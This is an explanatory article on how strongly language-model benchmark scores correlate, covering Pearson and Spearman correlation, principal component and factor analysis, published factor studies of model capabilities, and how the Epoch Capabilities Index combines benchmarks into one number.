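# Correlation between language-model capabilities, and what one trend says about overall progress

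## What is being asked, and how is correlation between capabilities measured?

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and do many other tasks described in words. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might, for example, contain a few hundred competition mathematics problems and give a point for each correct final answer. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even when the tasks seem to have little in common. Several researchers have tried to measure how strong this tendency is, mostly with methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests.

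Correlation between capabilities matters to anyone who forecasts AI progress. Suppose a forecaster has several years of data showing steady improvement in coding. She also wants to know about other capabilities, such as legal drafting, planning experiments, and running a small business, but for most of them she has a few scattered scores or nothing. She can use the coding trend to estimate progress in the rest only if capabilities move together.

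But "capabilities move together" can mean at least three things:

- Scores correlate across models. A model that beats another at coding usually beats it at biology questions too.
- Skills improve at linked speeds over time. When coding advances by some amount, biology advances by an amount one could have predicted.
- Test scores track useful work. A model that gains ten points on a benchmark also gets more done for the people who use it.

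Most of the published evidence concerns correlation across models, which can't establish the other two claims. Suppose four successive models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on skill A, and 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 on skill B. The correlation between A and B is exactly 1, the highest possible value, yet B grows a fifth as fast as A. A forecaster who used A's trend to predict B would expect the fourth model to score 4 on skill B, but it scores 1.6.

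Real benchmarks behave somewhat like this. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) took five benchmarks whose scores all correlate positively with one another and fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date. The slopes ranged from 9 percentage points a year on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to 34 points a year on MATH, a set of competition problems. Percentage points are a poor measure of speed, because a model near the top of a test has little room left to gain. Still, no one could have worked out from the correlations which benchmark had the steeper line.

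Correlations between benchmarks are computed only from benchmark scores, so they do not show whether those scores predict performance on useful work. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that people care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about its score on a particular mathematics benchmark. Scores can misrepresent that ability, for instance when test questions have leaked into the training text. Psychologists had the same problem with human tests. Agreement between two tests could not solve it, so they compared people's test results with how they later did in jobs and education.

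### Frontier models, saturation and the time horizon

A frontier model is one that is among the most capable when it is released. Frontier models tend to saturate benchmarks, which means that the best models all score close to the maximum and the benchmark no longer separates them. Krakauer sets the threshold for saturation at scores above 90% and points out that it affects correlation, which depends on variation in scores. As models of the same period approach the maximum, the standard deviation of their scores shrinks towards zero, so a saturated benchmark may correlate weakly with everything else simply because its scores barely vary.

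METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a widely used measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Because the unit is time, forecasters can describe the horizon as doubling every so many months, which makes no sense for a score that stops at 100%. The measure is still limited by the length of METR's longest tasks. It is also based only on METR's own tasks, so applying it to other kinds of work again requires separate evidence.

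### Pearson and Spearman correlation

The usual correlation coefficient, Pearson's, starts from deviations. For each model, take its score on test A minus the average score on A, and the same for test B. Multiply the two deviations and add up the products over all models. Then divide by the square root of (the sum of squared A deviations times the sum of squared B deviations):

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²]

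In the toy case, the deviations for A are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and those for B are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their products add up to 1. The squares add up to 5 for A and 0.2 for B, and the square root of 5 × 0.2 is also 1, so r = 1. Dividing by this root rescales both skills to the same spread, which removes the difference in speed. That helps when comparing a score in percent with a score in minutes, but it means r can't show how fast each skill is growing.

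Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line. The relationship between two benchmarks is rarely a straight line, because scores on one level off while scores on the other are only starting to rise. Suppose five models score 10, 20, 35, 55 and 80 on a hard test and 40, 75, 90, 96 and 98 on an easy one. Both tests rank the models in the same order, but Pearson's r is only 0.82 because scores on the easy test level off just as scores on the hard one start to climb faster.

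Spearman's rank correlation deals with this by replacing each score with its rank (1st, 2nd, 3rd and so on) and then doing the same calculation. In the example, the rank correlation is exactly 1. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of benchmark results, uses rank correlation to compare benchmarks for this reason, and Kearns prefers it for similar reasons. Krakauer uses Pearson's, as does much of the literature on human tests. A correlation of 0.8 may therefore not mean the same thing in different studies.

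Using ranks does not solve the problem of saturation. The models at 96 and 98 on the easy test might swap places if someone rewrote a handful of questions. With only five models, swapping two neighbours lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.9, and swapping the first and third lowers it to 0.6. Five is a realistic number because few models have scores on every test, and Epoch AI sets its minimum at five shared models for each pair of benchmarks. Individual correlations in such a table are therefore rough. The average over many pairs is more reliable, but only to a degree, because the same few models appear in many of the pairs.

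### Spearman's schoolchildren and the positive manifold

The rank coefficient is named after Charles Spearman, an English psychologist who also made the finding that started this line of work. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared preparatory-school pupils' standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music with their ability to distinguish two tones of nearly identical pitch. All 15 correlations between pairs of these six measures were positive, from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for classics and French. The sample was tiny by modern standards, with 22 children in the pitch results, but psychologists have since found the same pattern in large and varied groups. They call it the positive manifold, meaning that every pair of tests correlates positively across the people who take them.

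Spearman's correlations were all positive, and they also formed a near-perfect hierarchy, in which whatever correlated best with one subject tended to correlate best with the others. If a single common factor causes all the agreement, and each test depends on it to its own degree, then the correlation between two tests is the product of their degrees of dependence. Any two rows of the table should therefore be proportional. Dividing the classics row by the English row gives 1.24 for French, 1.09 for mathematics, 1.22 for pitch and 1.24 for music. These ratios are close to constant, though the one for mathematics is a little lower. Spearman concluded that the correlations came from a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets leave open whether there is one function or several, and researchers have disagreed ever since about what produces such a factor.

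Imperfect measurement lowers correlations, so two tests of the same thing can correlate at well under 1. Spearman corrected for this by dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's results correlated at 0.74 with his own repeat attempts, the woman's at 0.36 with hers, and the two shooters' results at 0.52 with each other. The correction gives 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1.01, close to the true value of 1, since both had aimed at the same bands.

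Benchmark scores are also noisy, because they depend on which questions happened to be included and how the evaluator phrased them. This noise tends to make raw correlations between benchmarks understate the correlation between the underlying skills. Raw correlations can also be too high if two benchmarks share a quirk, such as an answer format that some models handle badly.

### From a table of scores to a first component

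Pairwise correlations become hard to take in with more than a handful of benchmarks, but principal component analysis (PCA) can condense them. PCA starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and its plain form needs every row to be complete. Meeting this requirement can mean dropping many models and benchmarks. Krakauer assembled 39 models and 14 benchmarks but had scores for fewer than half of the 546 cells. Keeping only five benchmarks (MMLU, MATH, the school arithmetic test GSM8K, the programming test HumanEval and the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond) left 19 models with a score in every column. Item response models, the kind behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, can handle missing scores.

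The analyst first standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that each benchmark has a variance of 1 and *k* benchmarks have a total variance of *k*. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights required to add up to 1 (otherwise bigger weights could increase the variance without limit). This weighted sum is the first component. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and its weights are the matching eigenvector. The second component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks. The eigenvalues add up to *k*, so the largest eigenvalue divided by *k* is the first component's share of the total variance.

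Suppose there are three benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.7 between every pair. By symmetry, the first component weights them equally, at 1/√3 each. The variance of this weighted sum is a third of the sum of all nine entries in the correlation matrix. Three of those entries are ones on the diagonal and the other six are 0.7, so the variance is (3 + 4.2) / 3 = 2.4. The total variance is 3, and the other two components split the remaining 0.6 evenly. As a check, the contrast between the first two benchmarks, with weights of 1/√2, −1/√2 and 0, has a variance of (1 + 1 − 1.4) / 2 = 0.3. The eigenvalues are therefore 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first component accounts for 2.4 / 3, or 80%, of the variance.

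In Krakauer's table of 19 models and five benchmarks, the eigenvalues are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The first component explains 90% of the variance, with nearly equal weights on all five benchmarks.

Like the correlations it is computed from, PCA on standardised scores ignores differences in scale between skills. In the toy case, the first component holds 100% of the variance and weights skills A and B equally. Standardising has stretched B's scores to match A's. A forecaster can therefore conclude that one number is enough to rank those four models, but not that one growth rate describes both skills.

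### Why the share depends on how many tests there are

The hand calculation generalises. When all *k* benchmarks correlate equally at a positive *r*, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* and every other eigenvalue is 1 − *r*, as *A Geometric Perspective on the Power of Principal Component Association Tests* (2017) sets out for a problem in genetics. Dividing by *k* gives the share of the first component:

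share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

which is the same as *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*. The extra term means that the share always exceeds the correlation, and with few benchmarks it can do so by a lot.

| Number of benchmarks | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 67% | 80% | 93% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 60% | 76% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% | 73% | 91% |
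| 50 | 2% | 22% | 51% | 71% | 90% |

The share of variance explained by the first component depends on the number of benchmarks as well as how strongly they correlate. The first component explains 47% of the variance for three benchmarks correlated at *r* = 0.2, and 46% for ten correlated at *r* = 0.4. To compare shares from different studies, one first has to work back to the average correlation.

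Sometimes the conclusion still holds after adjusting for the number of tests. Krakauer contrasts the 90% for language models with the 40–60% typical of human test batteries. On five tests, 90% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88. A large human battery with a share of 50% has an average correlation of a little under 0.5, and five tests correlating at 0.5 would give 60%. Adjusting for the number of tests therefore narrows the gap from 40 points to 30 but doesn't close it. The number of tests hardly matters when correlations are high, but middling and low shares are suspect, especially those from short lists of benchmarks.

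Real correlations are never all equal, but the formula holds up rather well with the average correlation in place of *r*. Krakauer split the models into four periods and ran PCA on four benchmarks within each. For three of the periods the average correlations were 0.72, 0.90 and 0.73, for which the formula gives 79%, 92.5% and 80%. PCA itself gave 79%, 92% and 80%. In the most recent period the average was 0.43, the formula gives 57%, and PCA gave 64%. A miss in that direction is what one would expect from uneven correlations. Equal weights always achieve the formula's figure, while PCA is free to choose better ones, for instance by leaning on a subset of tests that agree closely. *Generic Features in the Spectral Decomposition of Correlation Matrices* (2021) works this out properly, with lower bounds on the largest eigenvalue that depend on the spread of the correlations as well as their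 average. A large first component can thus go with a modest average correlation. (The four periods contain between three and eight models each, so they serve here as a check on the arithmetic and not as much of a finding about AI.)

### Factor analysis

Unlike PCA, factor analysis starts with an assumption about what produces the scores. Kearns writes this as *x* = *Lf* + *e*, where *x* is a model's list of benchmark scores, *f* holds its values on one or more hidden factors, *L* holds the loadings (how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor), and *e* is the part of each score specific to that benchmark. PCA amounts to the same equation with *e* set to zero, so its components include noise and other variation specific to single benchmarks.

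Factor analysis and PCA give different results in the three-benchmark case. A single factor reproduces correlations of 0.7 if each benchmark has a loading of √0.7, or about 0.84. The factor then accounts for 70% of each benchmark's variance, and the remaining 30% is specific to that benchmark. PCA's first component accounted for 80% because it also includes some of the benchmark-specific variance. The extra 10 points are the (1 − *r*)/*k* term in the formula. At *r* = 0.2 the gap is larger, with the factor explaining 20% of the variance and the first component 47%. When comparing two studies, it therefore helps to know which method and how many benchmarks each one used.

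Kearns looks beyond the share of variance explained to what the benchmarks measure. To claim that several mathematics benchmarks measure a distinct mathematical ability, one needs to show that they correlate with each other, and more strongly than they do with tests of something else. If MATH correlated as strongly with a geography quiz as with another mathematics test, the scores would give no reason to infer a specifically mathematical ability. High correlations among all benchmarks therefore help a forecaster who wants one curve to stand for many, but they make it harder to tell what that curve measures.

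### How many components are more than noise?

PCA returns a first component even on random numbers, and with few models that component can explain much of the variance by chance. The analyst therefore needs a way to tell whether it reflects real structure.

Kaiser's criterion, an old rule of thumb, keeps every component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, meaning that it explains more variance than a single benchmark does. *Tutorial on principal component analysis, with applications in R* (2021) applies it to three variables with eigenvalues of 1.74, 0.88 and 0.38 and keeps one component. Meeting the criterion can be weak evidence of a general factor, because under the equal-correlation formula any positive *r*, however small, puts the first eigenvalue above 1 and all the others below it. Ten benchmarks that correlate at 0.05 would pass as having a single general factor.

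Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn published in 1965, sets a higher bar. Krakauer ran it as follows. Take the table of scores and shuffle each column separately, so that every benchmark keeps its own set of scores but they now belong to random models. Whatever correlation remains is luck. Compute the eigenvalues, repeat 10,000 times, and see how large the first eigenvalue gets by chance. Keep the real first component only if its eigenvalue beats 95% of the shuffled ones, then do the same for the second component and any others. (Kearns compares the real eigenvalues with those of simulated random tables instead, to the same end.)

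For the 19 models and five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue had to exceed 2.06, and it was 4.50. The second had to exceed 1.48 and was only 0.35, so Krakauer kept one component. The stricter test changes the result for a table of nine models and six benchmarks. Its second eigenvalue was 1.49, which Kaiser's criterion would have accepted as a second dimension of ability. But the second eigenvalue exceeded 1.92 in one out of twenty shuffled tables of that size, so 1.49 is unremarkable. The threshold for the first component can also be high. With seven models and five benchmarks, the first component accounts for about 58% or more of the variance by chance in one shuffle out of twenty, which is roughly its actual share in human test batteries.

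Passing the test rules out only the hypothesis that scores are unrelated, which hardly anyone believes. The shuffling also treats the models as independent draws from some population, which they are not. Of Krakauer's 39 models, 21 come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and each company builds on its own earlier work. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing, in which case outsiders can calculate correlations only for those models.

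The number of components that pass also depends on the number of models. Kearns had 4,395 models, nearly all the entries on a public leaderboard for openly available models, with scores on 19 subtasks of the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Parallel analysis of these scores supported five factors, compared with one for Krakauer's 19 models. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in structure, because the two studies used different tasks and models. But the eigenvalues of random tables with thousands of rows are all close to 1, so a second or third factor has far less chance variation to exceed. With 19 rows, the analysis could easily have missed a real second factor of moderate size.

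## How strongly do scores on different tests go together?

The most direct answer is a table of rank correlations that Epoch AI calculated from its benchmark database. Epoch found a median correlation of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Two benchmarks from the same category had a median correlation of 0.79, and two from different categories 0.68. (The write-up gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, and one paragraph swaps the two category figures. Epoch AI's newsletter version has 15 benchmarks and the higher figure within categories.)

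These correlations can be converted into the chance that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order. For unrelated benchmarks, that chance is 50%. If scores follow a joint normal distribution, it is about 75% for a rank correlation of 0.68 and about 80% for 0.79. A forecaster who has only coding scores can therefore guess which of two models is better at mathematics almost as well as which is better on another coding test.

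Epoch warns that these correlations depend heavily on which models are included. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings have more room to differ from those of other tests. Epoch also correlated each benchmark with its Capabilities Index and found a median correlation of 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. These figures are less informative than they look because Epoch computes the index from the same benchmarks.

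### Two early factor studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public test suite. The average Pearson correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Scores on the school arithmetic test GSM8K correlated at 0.96 with scores on MATH, at 0.50 with HellaSwag (picking the most likely continuation of an everyday scene), and at 0.12 with judging whether film reviews were positive. A few correlations were slightly negative.

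They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances how well a model fits against how many factors it uses. The method suggested three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of ordinary text). Together the three factors explained 82% of the variance, but the model fit poorly. It scored 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, also produced three factors, with much the same tasks on each.

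Language modelling probably came out as a separate factor because the sample mixed models that had only learned to predict text with models that had also gone through instruction tuning, a further round of training on following requests. Instruction tuning correlated positively with the reasoning factor (0.44) and negatively with language modelling (−0.50). BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, which had no such tuning, scored highest on language modelling but were mediocre at the rest. If tuning a model to answer questions makes it worse at continuing arbitrary text, the two skills will correlate less in a sample that includes both kinds of model.

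In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied far more models and found a stronger common factor. They removed near-duplicates from 3,862 entries on a public leaderboard, which left 591 models with scores on 12 tests. All the correlations between tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical human test batteries. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the individual test scores and 94% of the variance in the models' total scores (an omega hierarchical of 0.94). The second figure is higher because the effects specific to single tests partly cancel out when the scores are added.

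Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors beneath the general one: reasoning, knowledge, reading and quantitative knowledge. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they dropped it. A simpler model fit the data, with a general factor and one smaller factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests.

Nine of the 12 tests are parts of a single benchmark, MMLU, and share its multiple-choice format. Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have inflated the general factor, and they note that none of the tests is spatial. They also note that the tests were unusually reliable, many of them having hundreds of questions, so noise did little to lower the correlations. The average correlation was 0.63 among the six shortest tests, compared with 0.73 overall. Both figures exceed the 0.55 to 0.60 found among the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard human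 intelligence test, so similarity and reliability probably explain only part of the gap between the model and human correlations.

The lowest correlation in their table, 0.35, is between two sets of questions that both come from MMLU's elementary mathematics section. Correcting for reliability with Spearman's formula raises it only to about 0.44. American history, by contrast, correlates at 0.95 with a mixture of law, business ethics and philosophy. The mathematics correlation is probably low because most of these models could not do the mathematics. They averaged 33% and 31% on the two sets, and blind guessing among four options earns 25%. On tests that are too hard, as on saturated ones, little of the variation between models' scores comes from the skill being tested.

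### Factor studies from 2026

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own evaluations. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They then gave ten models a set of tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, matrix puzzles shown as images, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. That figure is based on at most ten models and could be well off, but it suggests that the high correlations depend on the kinds of test that leaderboards include.

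Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The main analysis covered only the 96 of 548 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The mean rank correlation was 0.79, every pair was positive, and the first component explained 79% of the variance. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, which consists of tasks from real occupations, stand in for paid work or multi-step tool use. These four correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same set-up, so differences in evaluation method are less of a concern than in Epoch's database, which also includes outside results. However, Haznitrama and colleagues used the same leaderboard, so the two studies are not independent confirmations.

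Creativity tests show a similar pattern. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers 83 models in six creative domains and reports that one factor explains 81.5% of the variance in scores. Removing what a measure of fluid reasoning could predict lowered that share only to 76.8%, which the paper takes as evidence that the factor is more than reasoning ability. This control can't show that the factor is distinct from general capability, because any general capability the reasoning measure misses still affects the creativity scores.

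Scores correlate much less strongly on tasks modelled on human cognitive tests. *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models, with no missing scores. The first component explained 39% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept two dimensions. Working-memory tasks that correlate at 0.317 in people correlated at only 0.076 in models, even though each task gave highly repeatable results. Tests that draw on a shared ability in people apparently don't always do so in language models.

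Scores on safety benchmarks can even correlate negatively. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 language models and eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance, and only a three-factor statistical model fitted acceptably. Some of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard penalises refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. A strict model does well on the first kind and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, so the scores don't all correlate positively, however capable the models are.

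*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports the highest share, with a first component that explains 95% of the variance in ten models' scores on 23 tasks. The models ranged from GPT-5.4 to three small ones with 8 billion parameters, and most tests will separate models that differ this much in ability.

Even so, 95% is hard to reconcile with the audit's other results. It would mean that only about one task's worth of variance, out of 23, lies outside the first component. Yet within each of two pairs of tasks on nearly the same subject, the tasks ranked the models quite differently. Their correlations were 0.29 and 0.24 on Kendall's τ-b, a rank measure that usually runs lower than Spearman's. A few very weak models could have raised the Pearson correlations behind the PCA without changing the rank correlations much.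 A simpler explanation may be how the data were standardised. The paper describes standardising the columns of a table with tasks as rows and models as columns. If that is literally what was done, the PCA compared models across tasks, and the first component would mostly show that some tasks are harder than others for every model.

Berriche and colleagues also reran the benchmarks with standardised prompts, answer extraction and scoring. For the same models on the same benchmark, the rank correlation between the old and new results ranged from −0.47 to 0.73. Changing how a test is run therefore reordered these ten models at least as much as switching to a different test typically does in Epoch's table. Some of the original procedures were broken (one cut off a model's output at the first line break), but errors of this kind also affect raw correlations between benchmarks, which will often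 be too low as a result.

In the table below, "about" marks an average correlation worked back from the share of variance.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Largest component or factor | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | at least 58% | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% | 1, plus a smaller one |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | about 0.75 | 75% | 1 |
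| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79% | 1 |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | about 0.78 | 81.5% | 1 |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | human-style tasks | under 0.39 | 39% | 2 |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 | mixed signs | 47% | 3 |
| Berriche and colleagues | 10 | 23 | unclear | 95% | 1 |

### Why some studies find one factor and others three

The studies disagree less than the last column suggests. Burnell and colleagues did not report a first component, but with 27 tasks and an average correlation of 0.56, the formula for equal weights implies that it must explain at least 58% of the variance. Their three factors also correlated with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51. One can describe such data as three overlapping abilities or as one general factor with some structure left over, and the choice is partly a matter of convention.

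The number of factors a study finds also depends on its rule for keeping them. According to Zhu, another study extracted eight factors from 60 models on 44 benchmarks using Kaiser's criterion and a target for total variance explained. Parallel analysis usually keeps fewer, and it is especially strict when the first factor is large. In Zhu's data, the eigenvalues add up to 12, the number of benchmarks. The first is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven. For parallel analysis to keep the second factor, its eigenvalue had to exceed 1.57, almost two thirds of that remainder, because the threshold comes from random tables in which no factor accounts for most of the variance. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, so the factor was not kept, even though it made up over a third of the remainder.

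So "one factor" in these studies means that no second factor is large compared with chance, but smaller factors may still exist. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parallel analysis supported one dimension, but a one-factor model fitted badly, and they needed the knowledge-and-reading factor as well to describe the correlations. Zhu found that three factors predicted scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis a little better than a plain average did, at least with the linear methods that worked best.

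The rest of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests and models. Burnell and colleagues included four pure language-modelling tasks, while Zhu's battery has none. In *CogBattery*, narrowing the analysis to 12 key measures reduced two dimensions to one. The factor a test loads on can also depend on which other tests are included. TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, loaded on the reasoning factor in Burnell's study, but among safety benchmarks it formed a factor with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should decline.

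Kearns's main objection, which applies whichever number one prefers, is that the dominant factor in studies like these may largely be a proxy for model size. A single factor could therefore be well supported and still not be an ability.

### Epoch's principal components and the missing scores

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The largest were 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.29 for the coding test Aider Polyglot and 0.28 for a set of competition mathematics problems. Twelve benchmarks made up 80% of the total squared weight. A second component was borderline under parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise.

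Half of the variance is well below the 79% in Zhu's data. It implies an average correlation of at most about 0.5, which also looks low next to the median of 0.73 in Epoch's own table. The PCA used only benchmarks created since 2023, including sparsely covered ones that the correlation table left out, and some scores were missing.

Epoch kept models with at least eight scores and put the scores on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. It then filled each gap by the nearest-neighbour method, which averages the results of the five most similar models that have a score on that benchmark, giving closer models more weight. The two published lists of weights include 18 different benchmarks in total, so for a model with the minimum of eight scores, more than half the values were estimates.

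Could this have inflated the first component? A simple case shows that it can go either way. Suppose benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.5, every model has a score on A, and a random half of the models lack a score on B. If the analyst fills each gap with the best linear prediction from A, the correlation in the completed table rises to 0.63. The filled-in scores lie exactly on the line, without the scatter that real scores would have. In general, if a share *m* of the scores is missing and the true correlation is *r*, the result is

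*r* / √(1 − *m* + *mr*²)

If the analyst fills every gap with B's average instead, the correlation falls to *r*√(1 − *m*), or 0.35. Filling gaps from nearest neighbours should give results closer to the linear prediction when there are plenty of similar models, since models with similar scores on other tests tend to have similar general capability. On a benchmark that few models have taken, the five neighbours may not be similar at all, and then the filled-in scores are closer to an average. So the net effect on Epoch's "about half" is uncertain. But filling in scores can't explain the general pattern, because Zhu and Krakauer both found larger first components using only models with complete scores.

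### Claude models as an exception

Epoch's second component gives high positive weights to tests in which a model acts on its own over many steps. These include two tests of operating a computer, a test based on the factory-building game Factorio, and The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work. It gives negative weights to video understanding (−0.35), another visual test, VPCT (−0.28), and the hardest tier of the FrontierMath research mathematics problems (−0.26). Epoch calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Anthropic's Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.

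The five lowest are all OpenAI models, so one could equally call it a contrast between two companies. They include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, as expected, because the component is uncorrelated with general capability. Filling in missing scores may have increased the contrast. A Claude model's nearest neighbours are likely to include other Claude models, and if so, the method fills in its missing scores using the family's strengths and weaknesses.

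*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem with a different method. It fits the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, and leaves the missing scores blank. The statistical model predicts each score from a single capability number for the AI model and the properties of the benchmark. On average, these predictions explained 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40.

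The residual is the difference between the actual and the predicted score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. It still adds information beyond the PCA, because neither benchmark was among those with the largest weights on the second component.

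More recent models have the same profile. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) compares each Claude model's general index value with its values for software engineering and mathematics. Claude models scored above their general level on software in most generations, including recent ones, and below it on mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing. It was within 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, on a scale where 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

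All three analyses use Epoch's database, so an oddity in its scores could affect all of them. The May comparison also includes models with as few as two benchmarks in each subject, which makes a difference of about a point hard to distinguish from noise. The software advantage is the better supported of the two findings because it has lasted across most generations. A forecast based mainly on Claude's software scores would therefore somewhat overestimate its mathematics scores, even though the two subjects are strongly correlated overall.

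## How does the Epoch Capabilities Index turn many tests into one number?

No single benchmark can measure AI progress for long. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition math problems. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME. GSM8K has almost no room left to measure the progress between these two models, while nearly every model weaker than GPT-4 scores close to zero on OTIS Mock AIME. Epoch AI, which published these scores, says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Measuring progress over a longer period therefore requires combining several benchmarks.

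Averaging each model's scores would give misleading rankings, because different models take different tests. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023, scored 70% on GSM8K. OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 77% on OTIS Mock AIME and 11% on the research mathematics problems of FrontierMath, for an average of 44%. Llama 2-70B has the higher average only because its one test was far easier.

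Examiners have the same problem when students sit different papers, and they usually solve it with item response models. These models give each student an ability and each question (or "item") a difficulty and a slope. The probability of a right answer depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, and the slope sets how sharply it changes with that gap. The examiner estimates all of these together from the answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula, with AI models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of questions. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, used benchmark averages because many benchmarks have no public question-by-question results.

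### Capability, difficulty and slope

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of an AI model on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the AI model's capability, which Epoch reports as its ECI value. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes that point. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

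Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 140 on WeirdML, 0.08 × (140 − 145.4) = −0.432, so the predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^0.432), or 0.39. The table also includes ECIs of 155 and 173, which Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* reports for GPT-5.2 and the best model on the index.

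| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 24% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 155 | 68% | 88% |
| 173 | 90% | over 99% |

(Epoch's own table has 25% for ARC-AGI at 140, presumably because it uses the unrounded slope.)

As ECI rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises by 48 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML. From 155 to 173, it rises by about 11 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 22 on WeirdML. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates models sharply over a narrow range and then saturates. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a sign of how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one can soon do most of them.

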